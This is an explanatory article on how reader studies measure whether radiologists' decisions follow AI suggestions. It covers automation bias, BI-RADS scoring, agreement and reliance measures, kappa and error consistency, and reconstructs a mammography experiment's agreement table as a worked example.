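# Measuring how closely radiologists' decisions follow AI suggestions in reader studies

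## What a reader study records and what agreement with AI can mean

A reader study is an experiment in which several clinicians interpret the same set of medical images under controlled conditions. Researchers use these studies to measure how accurately people read a given kind of scan and how software changes their readings. In a study of artificial intelligence (AI), radiologists see the system's suggestions alongside some or all of the images, and researchers compare the radiologists' decisions with the correct answers and with the suggestions. The decisions often match the suggestions, sometimes because the radiologist followed the AI and sometimes because both recognised the same cancer, and researchers cannot tell which happened from the match alone.

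### Readers, cases and the right answer

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on software that marks suspicious parts of an image, describes the usual plan for a reader study. A group of readers interprets a set of cases under at least two conditions, typically without the software (unaided reading) and with it. If every reader reads every case, the design is "fully crossed", which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. Because cancer is rare among screened women, researchers usually add cancer cases to the set. FDA acknowledges that readers may notice the high number of cancers and change how they read. Readers also know that no patient's care depends on their answers.

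The readers in a study should resemble the people who will use the software, and not all of those people are fully trained radiologists. The readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 British study, were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers. Their experience ranged from three to 36 years, and only one had used AI before. The nine readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), a study of MR angiography scans, ranged from residents with less than about a year of neuroradiology experience to board-certified neuroradiologists.

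Researchers score readers against a reference standard, the answer they treat as true for each case. It can come from pathology, follow-up or expert judgment. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the researchers confirmed cancers by pathology and counted a woman as free of cancer after a normal two-year follow-up. When experts supply the answer, the FDA advises that they not also serve as readers in the study. A reference standard can be wrong, in which case a reader's correct decision is counted as an error.

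Sensitivity and specificity summarise a reader's performance against the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader calls negative. Both need a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman for further tests, and neither calculation uses the AI's answer.

Mammography readers usually record something finer than yes or no. They use BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) ties each category to a likelihood of cancer and a next step:

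| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | From 2% to just under 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |

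The steps between categories are uneven. A change from category 3 to 4 means a woman is sent for a biopsy, but going from 4 to 5 doesn't alter the next step. Category 4 is also very wide, so two readers can both choose it even if they view the lesion quite differently.

### What the AI shows, and when

An AI suggestion can take several forms. A category on the reader's own scale is the simplest to compare with the reader's decision. In the mammography experiment in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), for example, the 92 radiologists could call up a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. Other systems give a probability or a risk score. Many mark a region of the image, and some overlay a heatmap coloured by how suspicious the system rates each area. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, instead tested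 a written message beside the mammogram, partly because marks on the image capture attention and cover breast tissue.

Products often combine these forms. The software in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and also marked suspicious regions (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*).

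What counts as agreement depends on the form of the AI's suggestion. If the AI suggests a category, researchers can check whether the reader chose the same one. If it gives a probability, they must choose a cut-off before they can compare it with the reader's decision. If it marks a region, they need a rule about location, such as how much the reader's mark must overlap the AI's, because a radiologist and an AI can both classify a breast as suspicious based on different spots. A heatmap without a category or score gives no single answer to compare with the reader's.

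The timing of the AI suggestion also affects what a study records. In sequential reading, the reader records a decision, then sees the suggestion and may revise, which gives two decisions per case to compare with the suggestion. In concurrent reading, the suggestion is available from the start, so there is only one decision to compare. The MASAI readers worked sequentially, first without the marks and then with them, whereas readers in the aneurysm study were told to look at the AI's annotations before the original images. Among 22 experiments on reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), most of them with lay participants, 20 used a sequential or multi-step procedure and four used a concurrent one (some used both).

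### Where the worry came from

The idea that a suggestion might lead a reader to make an error came to medicine from aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka described four years of research on what she and her collaborators called "automation bias". They expected two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

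One of her experiments put 80 students through simulated flight tasks, some with a monitoring aid and some without. The aid gave no alert for six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who relied on the gauges alone. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84, so an aid can improve average performance while also leading people into errors.

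The problem arose in radiology with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that placed prompts on mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to prompt. The readers' average sensitivity was only 52%, and they did especially badly on the unprompted cancers. This result is consistent with automation bias, but it could equally mean that those cancers were hard for both people and software to detect.

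So the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD. Sensitivity was significantly higher in this second group, and the gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had missed. The difficulty of the cases alone could not easily explain this difference. The evidence is not proof, because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first result and could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. Later work has found a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories. Accuracy fell sharply at every level of experience when the suggestions were wrong.

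### One match, several histories

A mammogram shows a small mass in the left breast, and the AI assigns it category 4. The radiologist, who could see the AI's suggestion from the start, also records category 4. Reports use such a match as evidence for four different things: agreement, association, influence and appropriate reliance.

**Agreement** means that the two answers are the same. For the imagined mammogram it holds, and nobody needs to know anything else to say so. The agreement rate is the share of all decisions that match:

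agreement rate = (number of decisions equal to the AI suggestion) ÷ (number of decisions)

Researchers can calculate agreement between a reader and an AI even when the reader never saw the AI's output. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (2012) describes three earlier studies that compared the output of computer-aided detection (CAD) software with readings radiologists had already made. Such a comparison shows where the software and the radiologists agree or differ, but not how the software affects radiologists' decisions, because these radiologists decided without it.

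**Association** means that the decision varies with the suggestion. One mammogram cannot show this. It takes a set of cases, some where the AI shows category 4 and some where it shows something else, and a comparison of two proportions:

P(reader records 4 | AI shows 4) and P(reader records 4 | AI shows another category)

If the two differ, decision and suggestion are associated. Either agreement or association can occur without the other. A reader who always chose one category below the AI's would never agree with it, but the AI's suggestions would perfectly predict the reader's decisions. If the AI showed category 4 on every case, a reader who chose 4 most of the time would agree often, but association could not be measured because the suggestion never varied. Association also arises without any influence, because both the radiologist and the AI tend to assign a high category to an obvious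 cancer and a low one to a clear breast. Alberdi and colleagues first found that readers missed the cancers that CAD missed, but this association did not establish the cause.

**Influence** means that showing the suggestion changed the decision. If D₁ is the category the radiologist records with the suggestion on the screen, and D₀ is the category the same radiologist would have recorded for the same mammogram without it, then influence is present when D₁ differs from D₀. In the imagined case, D₁ is 4, but D₀ is unknown because the radiologist never read the image without the AI. If D₀ was also 4, the AI didn't change the decision. If D₀ was 3, the AI changed a six-month follow-up into a biopsy. Influence can also push a reader away from the suggestion. For example, a radiologist who distrusts the software might give a lesion a lower category because the software gave it a higher one, and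 an agreement rate would count that decision as independent.

**Appropriate reliance** also depends on whether following the suggestion was the right choice. Reliance here means adopting the AI's answer where it differs from the reader's own judgment. This is appropriate when the AI is right, but the reader should keep their own answer when the AI is wrong. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore requires the reference standard as well as D₀.

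The table below gives four possible histories of the imagined mammogram. In each, the AI shows category 4 and the radiologist records category 4. The last two columns label each history under two schemes that Raees and Papangelis compare. The traditional scheme uses only the final decision and whether the advice was correct. The other, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the reader's initial decision and covers only cases where the reader and the AI first disagreed.

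| Reader's category without AI | Reference category | Did the AI change the decision? | Traditional label | Label using the initial decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | No | Appropriate reliance | Not applicable |
| 3 | 4 | Yes | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| 4 | 3 | No | Over-reliance | Not applicable |

A concurrent study records the AI suggestion, the final decision and the reference category, but not the reader's category without AI, which is the table's first column. Without that column, researchers can't tell the first row from the second or the third from the fourth, even with a perfect reference standard. Researchers who use the traditional label credit the AI in the first row for a decision the radiologist would have made anyway, and blame reliance on AI in the fourth for the radiologist's own mistake.

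Two complications remain even when D₀ is known. The first is that whether the radiologist was right to follow the AI depends on whether the researchers use a BI-RADS category or the presence of cancer as the reference truth. If a biopsy of the imagined mass finds no cancer, category 4 was not necessarily a mistake, because it covers lesions with a likelihood of cancer as low as 2%.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis define it as accepting incorrect advice, while Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues define it as agreeing with the AI after little or no reflection. A radiologist who accepts the AI's correct category 4 without looking properly at the image over-relies only by the second definition. Final decisions alone cannot show whether this happened, because they do not record how the radiologist reached them.

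### Why the difference matters

A hospital needs to know what happens when the AI is wrong. If its radiologists reach their decisions independently, the AI's failure to detect a cancer may do little harm. By contrast, Conti and colleagues describe a hypothetical busy screening session in which the AI flags nothing, the radiologist quickly signs the report as negative, and a small mass goes undetected. Regulators need evidence other than agreement. US rules for the devices covered by FDA's guidance require developers to show that the device improves reader performance, and readers can agree with a device that doesn't improve it. Developers need to know whether radiologists are ignoring correct suggestions or accepting wrong ones, because both can produce the same disappointing accuracy but need different remedies. Making the suggestions more persuasive would help in the first case and do harm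 in the second.

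## Building the agreement table from a mammography experiment

Researchers need only the readers' final decisions, the AI's suggestions and a reference standard to sort the decisions into a table and measure how often readers and the AI were both right or both wrong. The experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues is a good worked example because the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

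### The experiment

The 92 radiologists took part online, on their own computers. About two-thirds were from Iran and the rest from Europe. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had no experience with AI or CAD. They all read the same 15 mammograms in the same order and gave each breast a BI-RADS category from 1 to 5, for 30 decisions per radiologist and 2,760 in all.

The reference category for each breast came from the original clinical report, which was based on two readings, and from a third reading by an independent expert. A "right" decision here means the right BI-RADS category, not a correct cancer diagnosis.

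The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists that they came from a real AI. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 matched the reference category. The other eight were wrong, each for one breast in a different mammogram. Six were off by one category and the other two were off by two. Four were too high and four were too low. The researchers wanted enough errors to study, but not so many that radiologists would stop trusting the suggestions.

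Each suggestion stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked "Show AI suggestion", which radiologists did for 84% of the mammograms. They chose the right category in 65% of decisions when they had opened the suggestion and 61% when they had not. Because the radiologists chose when to open it, this gap doesn't measure the AI's effect. The breasts they classified correctly without opening the suggestion were usually clearly normal or clearly abnormal.

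Some radiologists could also view heatmaps or numerical explanations, and some watched a video about the strengths or weaknesses of AI. None of this significantly changed their errors, so the table below pools all the groups.

### Reconstructing the table

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues published percentages, so the counts of matching decisions here are approximate. With 92 radiologists, the 22 right suggestions account for 22 × 92 = 2,024 decisions and the eight wrong ones for 8 × 92 = 736. Radiologists chose the reference category in 78% of decisions with a right suggestion (about 1,579) and 28% of those with a wrong one (about 206).

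The researchers also compared the type of each decision (right, too high or too low) with the type of the suggestion. When the suggestion was too low, 73% of the 368 decisions (about 269) were also too low. When it was too high, 58% of the 368 decisions (about 213) were also too high. Radiologists therefore made the same type of error as the AI in about 482 decisions. About 48 others were wrong in the opposite direction.

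**Reconstructed from rounded percentages; these are not published counts**

| | Right decision | Same type of error as the AI | Other error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | 1,579 | – | 445 | 2,024 |
| Wrong suggestion | 206 | 482 | 48 | 736 |
| Total | 1,785 | 482 | 493 | 2,760 |

Rounding alone could change the 1,579 by about ten decisions either way. It is also unclear which decisions the percentages cover. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe the 78% and 28% in their results as accuracy when the AI offered right or wrong suggestions, but in their discussion as accuracy when radiologists consulted those suggestions. The reconstruction assumes the percentages cover all 2,760 decisions. If they cover only the suggestions that radiologists opened, the true counts are about 16% smaller, but the measures below would hardly change because they depend on proportions.

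The 73% and the 58% are not enough to show that radiologists follow a falsely reassuring suggestion more readily than a falsely alarming one, because the whole difference could come from one breast. There were only four suggestions of each kind, and one of the alarming ones, for the left breast in the tenth mammogram, had no visible effect on the average decision. If nobody had shared that error, the rate for the other three alarming suggestions would be 77%.

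### Measuring the association

The simplest measure is agreement in type, the share of decisions that were right, too high or too low when the suggestion was the same:

agreement in type = (1,579 + 482) ÷ 2,760 ≈ 75%

Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed used some kind of agreement rate. To compare decisions after right and wrong suggestions, researchers can reduce the table to two rows (suggestion right or wrong) and two columns (decision right or wrong). This combines the two kinds of error after a wrong suggestion into 482 + 48 = 530 wrong decisions.

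The **risk difference** is one probability minus another. "Risk" is the statistical term for the probability of any outcome, including a good one, and here the outcome is a right decision:

risk difference = 1,579/2,024 − 206/736 = 78% − 28% = 50 percentage points

The **odds ratio** compares the odds in the same two groups. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*). The odds of a right decision were 1,579 to 445 (about 3.5) when the suggestion was right and 206 to 530 (about 0.39) when it was wrong.

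odds ratio = (1,579 ÷ 445) ÷ (206 ÷ 530) ≈ 9.1

Because the published percentages are rounded, the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 8.6 to 9.6. Radiologists were 2.8 times as likely to be right when the suggestion was right (78% against 28%), not nine times as likely. Monaghan and colleagues warn that an odds ratio always looks more extreme than the ratio of probabilities, and that the gap widens as the outcome becomes more common. The gap is wide here because right decisions were very common. Reporting guidelines for clinical trials recommend giving an absolute measure, such as the risk difference, as well as a relative one, and reader studies would benefit from doing the same.

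The **phi coefficient** summarises the table as a correlation. If *a* and *b* are the right and wrong decisions with a right suggestion, and *c* and *d* are the right and wrong decisions with a wrong suggestion, then

phi = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)] ≈ 0.46

A phi of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, show that phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, and that it can reach 1 only if the row and column totals match. In the mammography experiment, 2,024 decisions had a right suggestion but only 1,785 decisions were right. Even if every right decision had followed a right suggestion, phi would have been no higher than 0.82. Some researchers divide phi by its maximum, which gives 0.57 here. Olivier and Bell prefer odds ratios because they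 have no such maximum.

Olivier and Bell treat an odds ratio of 3 as large when planning the size of a study with two equal groups. An odds ratio of 9 is far above that, but it doesn't mean the AI's influence was equally large, because none of these measures compares aided with unaided reading.

### Appropriate and inappropriate agreement

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report two further percentages that are easy to misread. "Inappropriate agreement" is the share of all agreements in which the AI was wrong. "Appropriate disagreement" is the share of all disagreements in which the radiologist was right. They put these at 23% and 30%. The reconstructed table gives almost the same values:

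inappropriate agreement = 482 ÷ (1,579 + 482) ≈ 23%

appropriate disagreement = 206 ÷ (445 + 206 + 48) ≈ 29%

Radiologists made the same type of error as the AI in 482 of the 736 decisions with a wrong suggestion, or 65%. The 23% is much lower because its denominator also includes all the agreements with right suggestions, which were far more common. Radiologists agreed with 78% of right suggestions and 65% of wrong ones, so they distinguished between the two only modestly.

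Appropriate disagreement and the 28% accuracy figure have the same numerator, the 206 right decisions made after wrong suggestions. Dividing by all 736 decisions with a wrong suggestion gives 28%, the chance that a radiologist is right about a breast when the AI is wrong. Dividing by all 699 disagreements gives appropriate disagreement, the chance that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI is right. In most of those 699, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, and in another 48 both were wrong in opposite directions. The two percentages just happen to be close in this experiment.

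The choice of denominator matters most when researchers compare studies. The last column of this table shows what would happen if only three of the 30 suggestions were wrong, instead of eight, and the same radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as before.

| Measure | Eight of 30 wrong | Three of 30 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in type | 75% | 77% |
| Right decisions among those with a wrong suggestion | 28% | 28% |
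| Risk difference | 50 points | 50 points |
| Odds ratio | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Phi | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Inappropriate agreement | 23% | 9% |
| Appropriate disagreement | 29% | 12% |

Inappropriate agreement would fall by more than half, although the radiologists would be just as likely to follow any given error. A much smaller share of their disagreements would be with wrong suggestions. Phi would also drop, because it depends on how many suggestions are right. Researchers comparing two AI systems with different error rates should therefore calculate radiologists' accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions. In practice, radiologists might also trust a more accurate AI more, which would change their responses.

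How researchers count disagreements matters just as much. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) looked only at findings where five or more radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of 86 (88%). Requiring a majority left out mistakes made by one or two people, whereas Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues counted every individual disagreement. The 88% therefore does not show that these radiologists were three times better at overruling an AI than the mammography readers.

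### Exact scores or types of error

The 75% agreement rate counts two decisions as the same if both are too high or both are too low. Suppose the reference category for a breast is 2, the AI suggests 4 and the radiologist records 3. Both are too high, so they count as the same, even though the AI's category leads to a biopsy and the radiologist's leads to a follow-up in six months.

If researchers count only identical categories as agreement, the rate is between 57% and 75%. It is at least 57% because the 1,579 right decisions after right suggestions match exactly. How far it rises above that depends on how many of the 482 shared errors were also the same size. The rate is probably closer to 75%, since six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by just one category, and a radiologist who was off by one category in the same direction would have matched them exactly.

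Researchers must also decide how to count differences that have no clinical consequence. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both lead to routine screening. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by using only category 2 as the reference for normal breasts, but the radiologists could still choose category 1. An analysis of exact scores would count that choice as both an error and a disagreement with a correct AI suggestion.

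Averaging the errors creates a different problem, because decisions that are too high cancel out decisions that are too low. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues give a mean error of only 0.05 categories for radiologists with little experience of AI and 0.06 for those with more, even though 36% of all decisions were wrong. Mean error can show whether readers lean in the AI's direction on a particular breast, but not how often they agree with it.

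The scoring rule can make a large difference even when the readings are identical. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents assigned BI-RADS categories to 223 breasts, first without AI and four weeks later with it. The study compared the 2,230 readings with categories set by two experts.

| Rule for agreement with the experts | Without AI | With AI |
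|---|---|---|
| Same category | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| Within one category | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Same side of the line between categories 3 and 4 | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Category 4 or 5, where the experts also chose 4 or 5 | 72.0% | 82.3% |

These residents matched the experts' exact categories less than half the time, and AI made almost no difference to that rate. But agreement on the breasts that the experts considered suspicious improved by ten points with AI. The 90.9% is high partly because everyone considered most breasts unsuspicious. These figures measure agreement with experts, but researchers face the same choice of measure when they compare readers with an AI.

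The AI in this study reported either no findings or a low, medium or high level of suspicion, not a BI-RADS category. To compare readers with it, researchers would first have to map each level to a BI-RADS category, and a different mapping would produce a different agreement rate.

### Breasts or patients

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did most of their analysis by breast but some of it by mammogram, which halves the number of observations to 1,380. Analysing by mammogram also lowers the AI's apparent accuracy from 73% to 47%. The AI was right in 22 of its 30 suggestions for individual breasts, but each of the eight errors was in a different mammogram, so it was right about both breasts in only seven of 15 women.

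The agreement rate by woman cannot be calculated from the rate by breast alone. If 75% of breast decisions agree in type with the AI, decisions for both breasts could agree in anywhere from about 50% to 75% of mammograms. The share would be near 50% if radiologists tended to disagree with the AI about only one breast per woman, and near 75% if their disagreements usually covered both.

Instead of requiring both breasts to match, researchers could score each patient by the higher of her two categories, since a woman needs further tests if either breast is suspicious. An AI that correctly gives the left breast a 5 but gives the right breast a 3 instead of a 2 would then count as correct for that patient. But if the AI assigns category 4 to the left breast and the radiologist assigns it to the right, they would count as agreeing even though they suspect different breasts.

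The study of fractures in children shows how much this choice can matter. AI raised agreement among the radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74 when measured by examination and from 0.57 to 0.78 by image, but only from 0.53 to 0.66 by individual fracture. Radiologists can agree that a child has a fracture without agreeing on which bones are broken.

The best unit for measuring how closely decisions follow an AI is usually the one on which the AI gives its suggestion, which was the breast in the mammography experiment. Scoring by patient makes more sense when researchers want to know how many women would have been called back unnecessarily or sent home with a missed abnormality.

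### Category or management

Recording both the BI-RADS category and the reader's recommendation is useful. The category is supposed to determine the next step, but readers do not always make the recommendation that goes with it, and an AI could affect one more than the other.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested this with 20 radiology residents. They used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional breast cases, which two radiologists checked and edited. The residents read descriptions of the scans but saw no images. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a sentence interpreting it. There were two versions of each case, one with an estimate that fitted the experts' view and one with a wrong estimate that was 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right one. Each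 resident saw every case once and was randomly assigned one of two sets of versions.

For each case the residents chose a BI-RADS category and, separately, recommended annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging or a biopsy. The researchers put the categories into three groups (1–2, 3 and 4–5) and counted a resident's choice as right if it fell in the same group as the experts' answer.

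| | Right estimate | Wrong estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right BI-RADS group | 72.7% | 62.0% | 10.7 points |
| Right management | 84.0% | 67.3% | 16.7 points |

The fall in management accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008) and the fall in BI-RADS accuracy was not (*p* = 0.060). This does not show that wrong estimates affected management more, because the researchers did not test the difference between the two falls. Nearly all of the fall in management accuracy was among the ten residents in their first three years of training, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The more advanced residents' accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.3%.

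The researchers then looked at the cases where the estimate was wrong but the resident still chose the right BI-RADS group. They report that in 18 of these 93 decisions (19.4%), the resident changed the management to follow the wrong estimate. Anyone scoring only the categories would have counted all 18 as successful resistance to the AI.

The design doesn't support the word "changed", though, because reading was concurrent and there is no earlier recommendation to compare. The radiologists also got the management wrong in 16% of cases where the estimate was right, so some of the 18 may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the AI.

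Dusunceli Atman and colleagues argue that management is more vulnerable than category, because a wrong category came with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. This figure does not fit their other results. Across the 150 evaluations with a wrong estimate, the residents gave 93 right categories and 101 right recommendations. If 18 of the 93 (19.4%) came with the wrong management, at most 75 evaluations had both right. At least 26 of the 101 right recommendations must then have come with a wrong category, which is 17% of the 150 evaluations. The study gives good evidence that residents can choose the right category and still recommend the wrong management, but it does not establish that AI affects management more than category.

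Recording both decisions also requires a rule for combining them. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted a resident's response as automation bias if either the category or the management matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so their rate can't be lower than the rate for either decision alone. That rate isn't comparable with the 65% of shared errors in the mammography experiment, where radiologists gave only a category.

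## Why agreement is high when AI and radiologist are both often right

A radiologist and an AI that are both usually right will usually give the same answer. Researchers need to know how much of the 75% agreement in type in the mammography experiment would arise from accuracy alone before they can treat it as evidence that the AI influenced the radiologists.

### Agreement from accuracy alone

Suppose a radiologist and an AI separately decide whether each of many mammograms shows cancer. The radiologist is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that the radiologist is no more likely to be right on a case the AI gets right than on one it gets wrong. With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right and whenever both are wrong:

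expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

| Accuracy of each | Both right | Both wrong | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |

Agreement can also change without any change in the AI's influence on the radiologist. If a radiologist is 90% accurate and a software update raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 95%, their expected agreement rises from 74% to 86%, even if the radiologist never looks at the AI's output.

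On a scale with more than two categories, two wrong answers can differ, so the second term of the formula shrinks. This makes little difference for accurate judges, because that term is already small.

### Why Cohen's kappa does not solve the problem

Researchers often try to remove chance agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, one of the two most common measures in the studies covered by *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a 2023 review. As *Beyond kappa* explains, the calculation compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two judges' answers were unrelated. If the radiologist calls a share *r* of cases positive and the AI a share *a*, then

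chance agreement = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

In the first line, *r* and *a* are rates of positive answers, whereas *p* and *q* in the similar-looking formula for expected agreement were rates of right answers. Kappa's "chance" agreement is therefore what we would expect from judges who give positive answers at their usual rates without looking at the images. Two people who can read a mammogram will normally agree more often than that, even if neither has seen the other's answer.

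If a radiologist and an AI each correctly classify 90% of cancers and 90% of healthy breasts, and they make their errors independently, with neither influencing the other, their kappa can still range from almost zero to 0.64, depending on how common cancer is in the set of cases.

| Share of cases with cancer | Positive answers from each judge | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
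| 50% | 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

Neither the 0.64 nor the 0.07 shows whether the radiologist follows or ignores the AI. The same radiologist and AI would also score higher in a reader study with many added cancers than in a screening clinic.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) uses veterinary data to demonstrate the problem. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but 52 of those 53 matches were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data to 27 matching "yes" and 26 matching "no" answers, agreement stayed at 88% but kappa rose to 0.77.

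Some alternatives depend less on prevalence. Prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two categories is twice the observed agreement minus one, would be 0.64 in every row of the table above. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports that another measure, AC1, can stay very close to the observed agreement when nearly all the matches fall in one category. AC1 would range from 0.64 to 0.78 in the table. Neither measure helps to detect influence, because both are high even for two judges who don't influence each other.

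These alternatives serve a different purpose. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* criticizes kappa in part for giving judges no credit for agreeing because of their expertise. That criticism is fair when researchers want to know whether two experts are reliable, but researchers who study influence need to subtract the agreement that comes from expertise.

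### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that does this, called error consistency. They wanted to know whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures. Their method marks every answer right or wrong and then applies the kappa formula to those marks:

observed consistency = share of cases that both judges get right or both get wrong

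expected consistency = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The two 90% accurate judges have observed and expected consistencies of 82%, so their error consistency is 0 at every prevalence. A positive value means the judges are both right or both wrong more often than expected from their accuracies, and a negative value means this happens less often than expected.

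Independent judges have an error consistency of zero when each is as accurate on cancers as on healthy breasts. Suppose instead that both catch 70% of cancers and clear 95% of healthy breasts, in a set that is half cancers. Their error consistency is then 0.11 even if neither has seen the other's answers, because cancers are harder for both.

In the reconstructed table for the mammography experiment, radiologist and AI were both right in 1,579 decisions and both wrong in 530, including the 48 in which they erred in opposite directions. The AI was right in 73.3% of decisions and the radiologists in 64.7%.

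observed consistency = (1,579 + 530) ÷ 2,760 ≈ 76.4%

expected consistency = (0.733 × 0.647) + (0.267 × 0.353) ≈ 56.8%

error consistency = (0.764 − 0.568) ÷ (1 − 0.568) ≈ 0.45

Radiologists and AI were right and wrong on the same breasts much more often than independent judges with the same accuracies would have been.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets such a number using a model in which one judge copies the other's response with a fixed probability and otherwise responds independently. Error consistency then equals the share of copied responses, multiplied by a correction factor if the two judges differ in accuracy. The factor here is about 0.91, which gives a copied share of 50%, matching the risk difference of 50 points.

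Radiologists could have produced these results by adopting the AI's answer in half of their decisions and being right 56% of the time in the other half. The same results could also have occurred if nobody had copied the AI and the breasts with wrong suggestions had been harder to classify.

We can judge whether 0.45 is high by comparing it with the error consistency between people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) makes this comparison for 45 vision models and ten human observers. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four shared errors with them as much as the people did with one another. A similar comparison would be useful in a reader study only if the radiologists read unaided. In the mammography experiment, every radiologist could open the same wrong suggestions, which could have made their errors more alike.

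### The upper limit and the margin of error

Error consistency can reach 1 only if both judges are equally accurate. Otherwise the less accurate one must make some errors alone, and the highest possible value is

maximum error consistency = 1 − |*p* − *q*| ÷ (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)

If an AI is 95% accurate and a trainee 75%, kappa cannot exceed 0.27, even if the trainee makes every one of the AI's mistakes. An expert whose accuracy is closer to the AI's could have a higher kappa while following the AI less, so comparing the two kappas directly would be misleading. In the mammography experiment, the maximum kappa is 0.80, and the observed kappa of 0.45 is 57% of that. Phi was also 57% of its maximum, because both statistics rescale the same association.

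Error consistency also stops being useful when accuracy is near perfect. Klein and colleagues point out that it is 0 when only one judge makes errors, however many, and undefined when neither does.

Small samples make this measure very imprecise. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Each radiologist in the mammography experiment made 30 decisions, so an interval for one radiologist would be about 0.7 wide, which is too wide to tell who follows the AI more.

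Klein and colleagues estimate the interval from existing data by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing trials at random from the results, with replacement, and recalculating error consistency each time. Treating all 2,760 mammography decisions as separate trials would give an interval only about 0.07 wide. That would be far too narrow, because the decisions concern just 30 breasts, only eight of which had a wrong suggestion.

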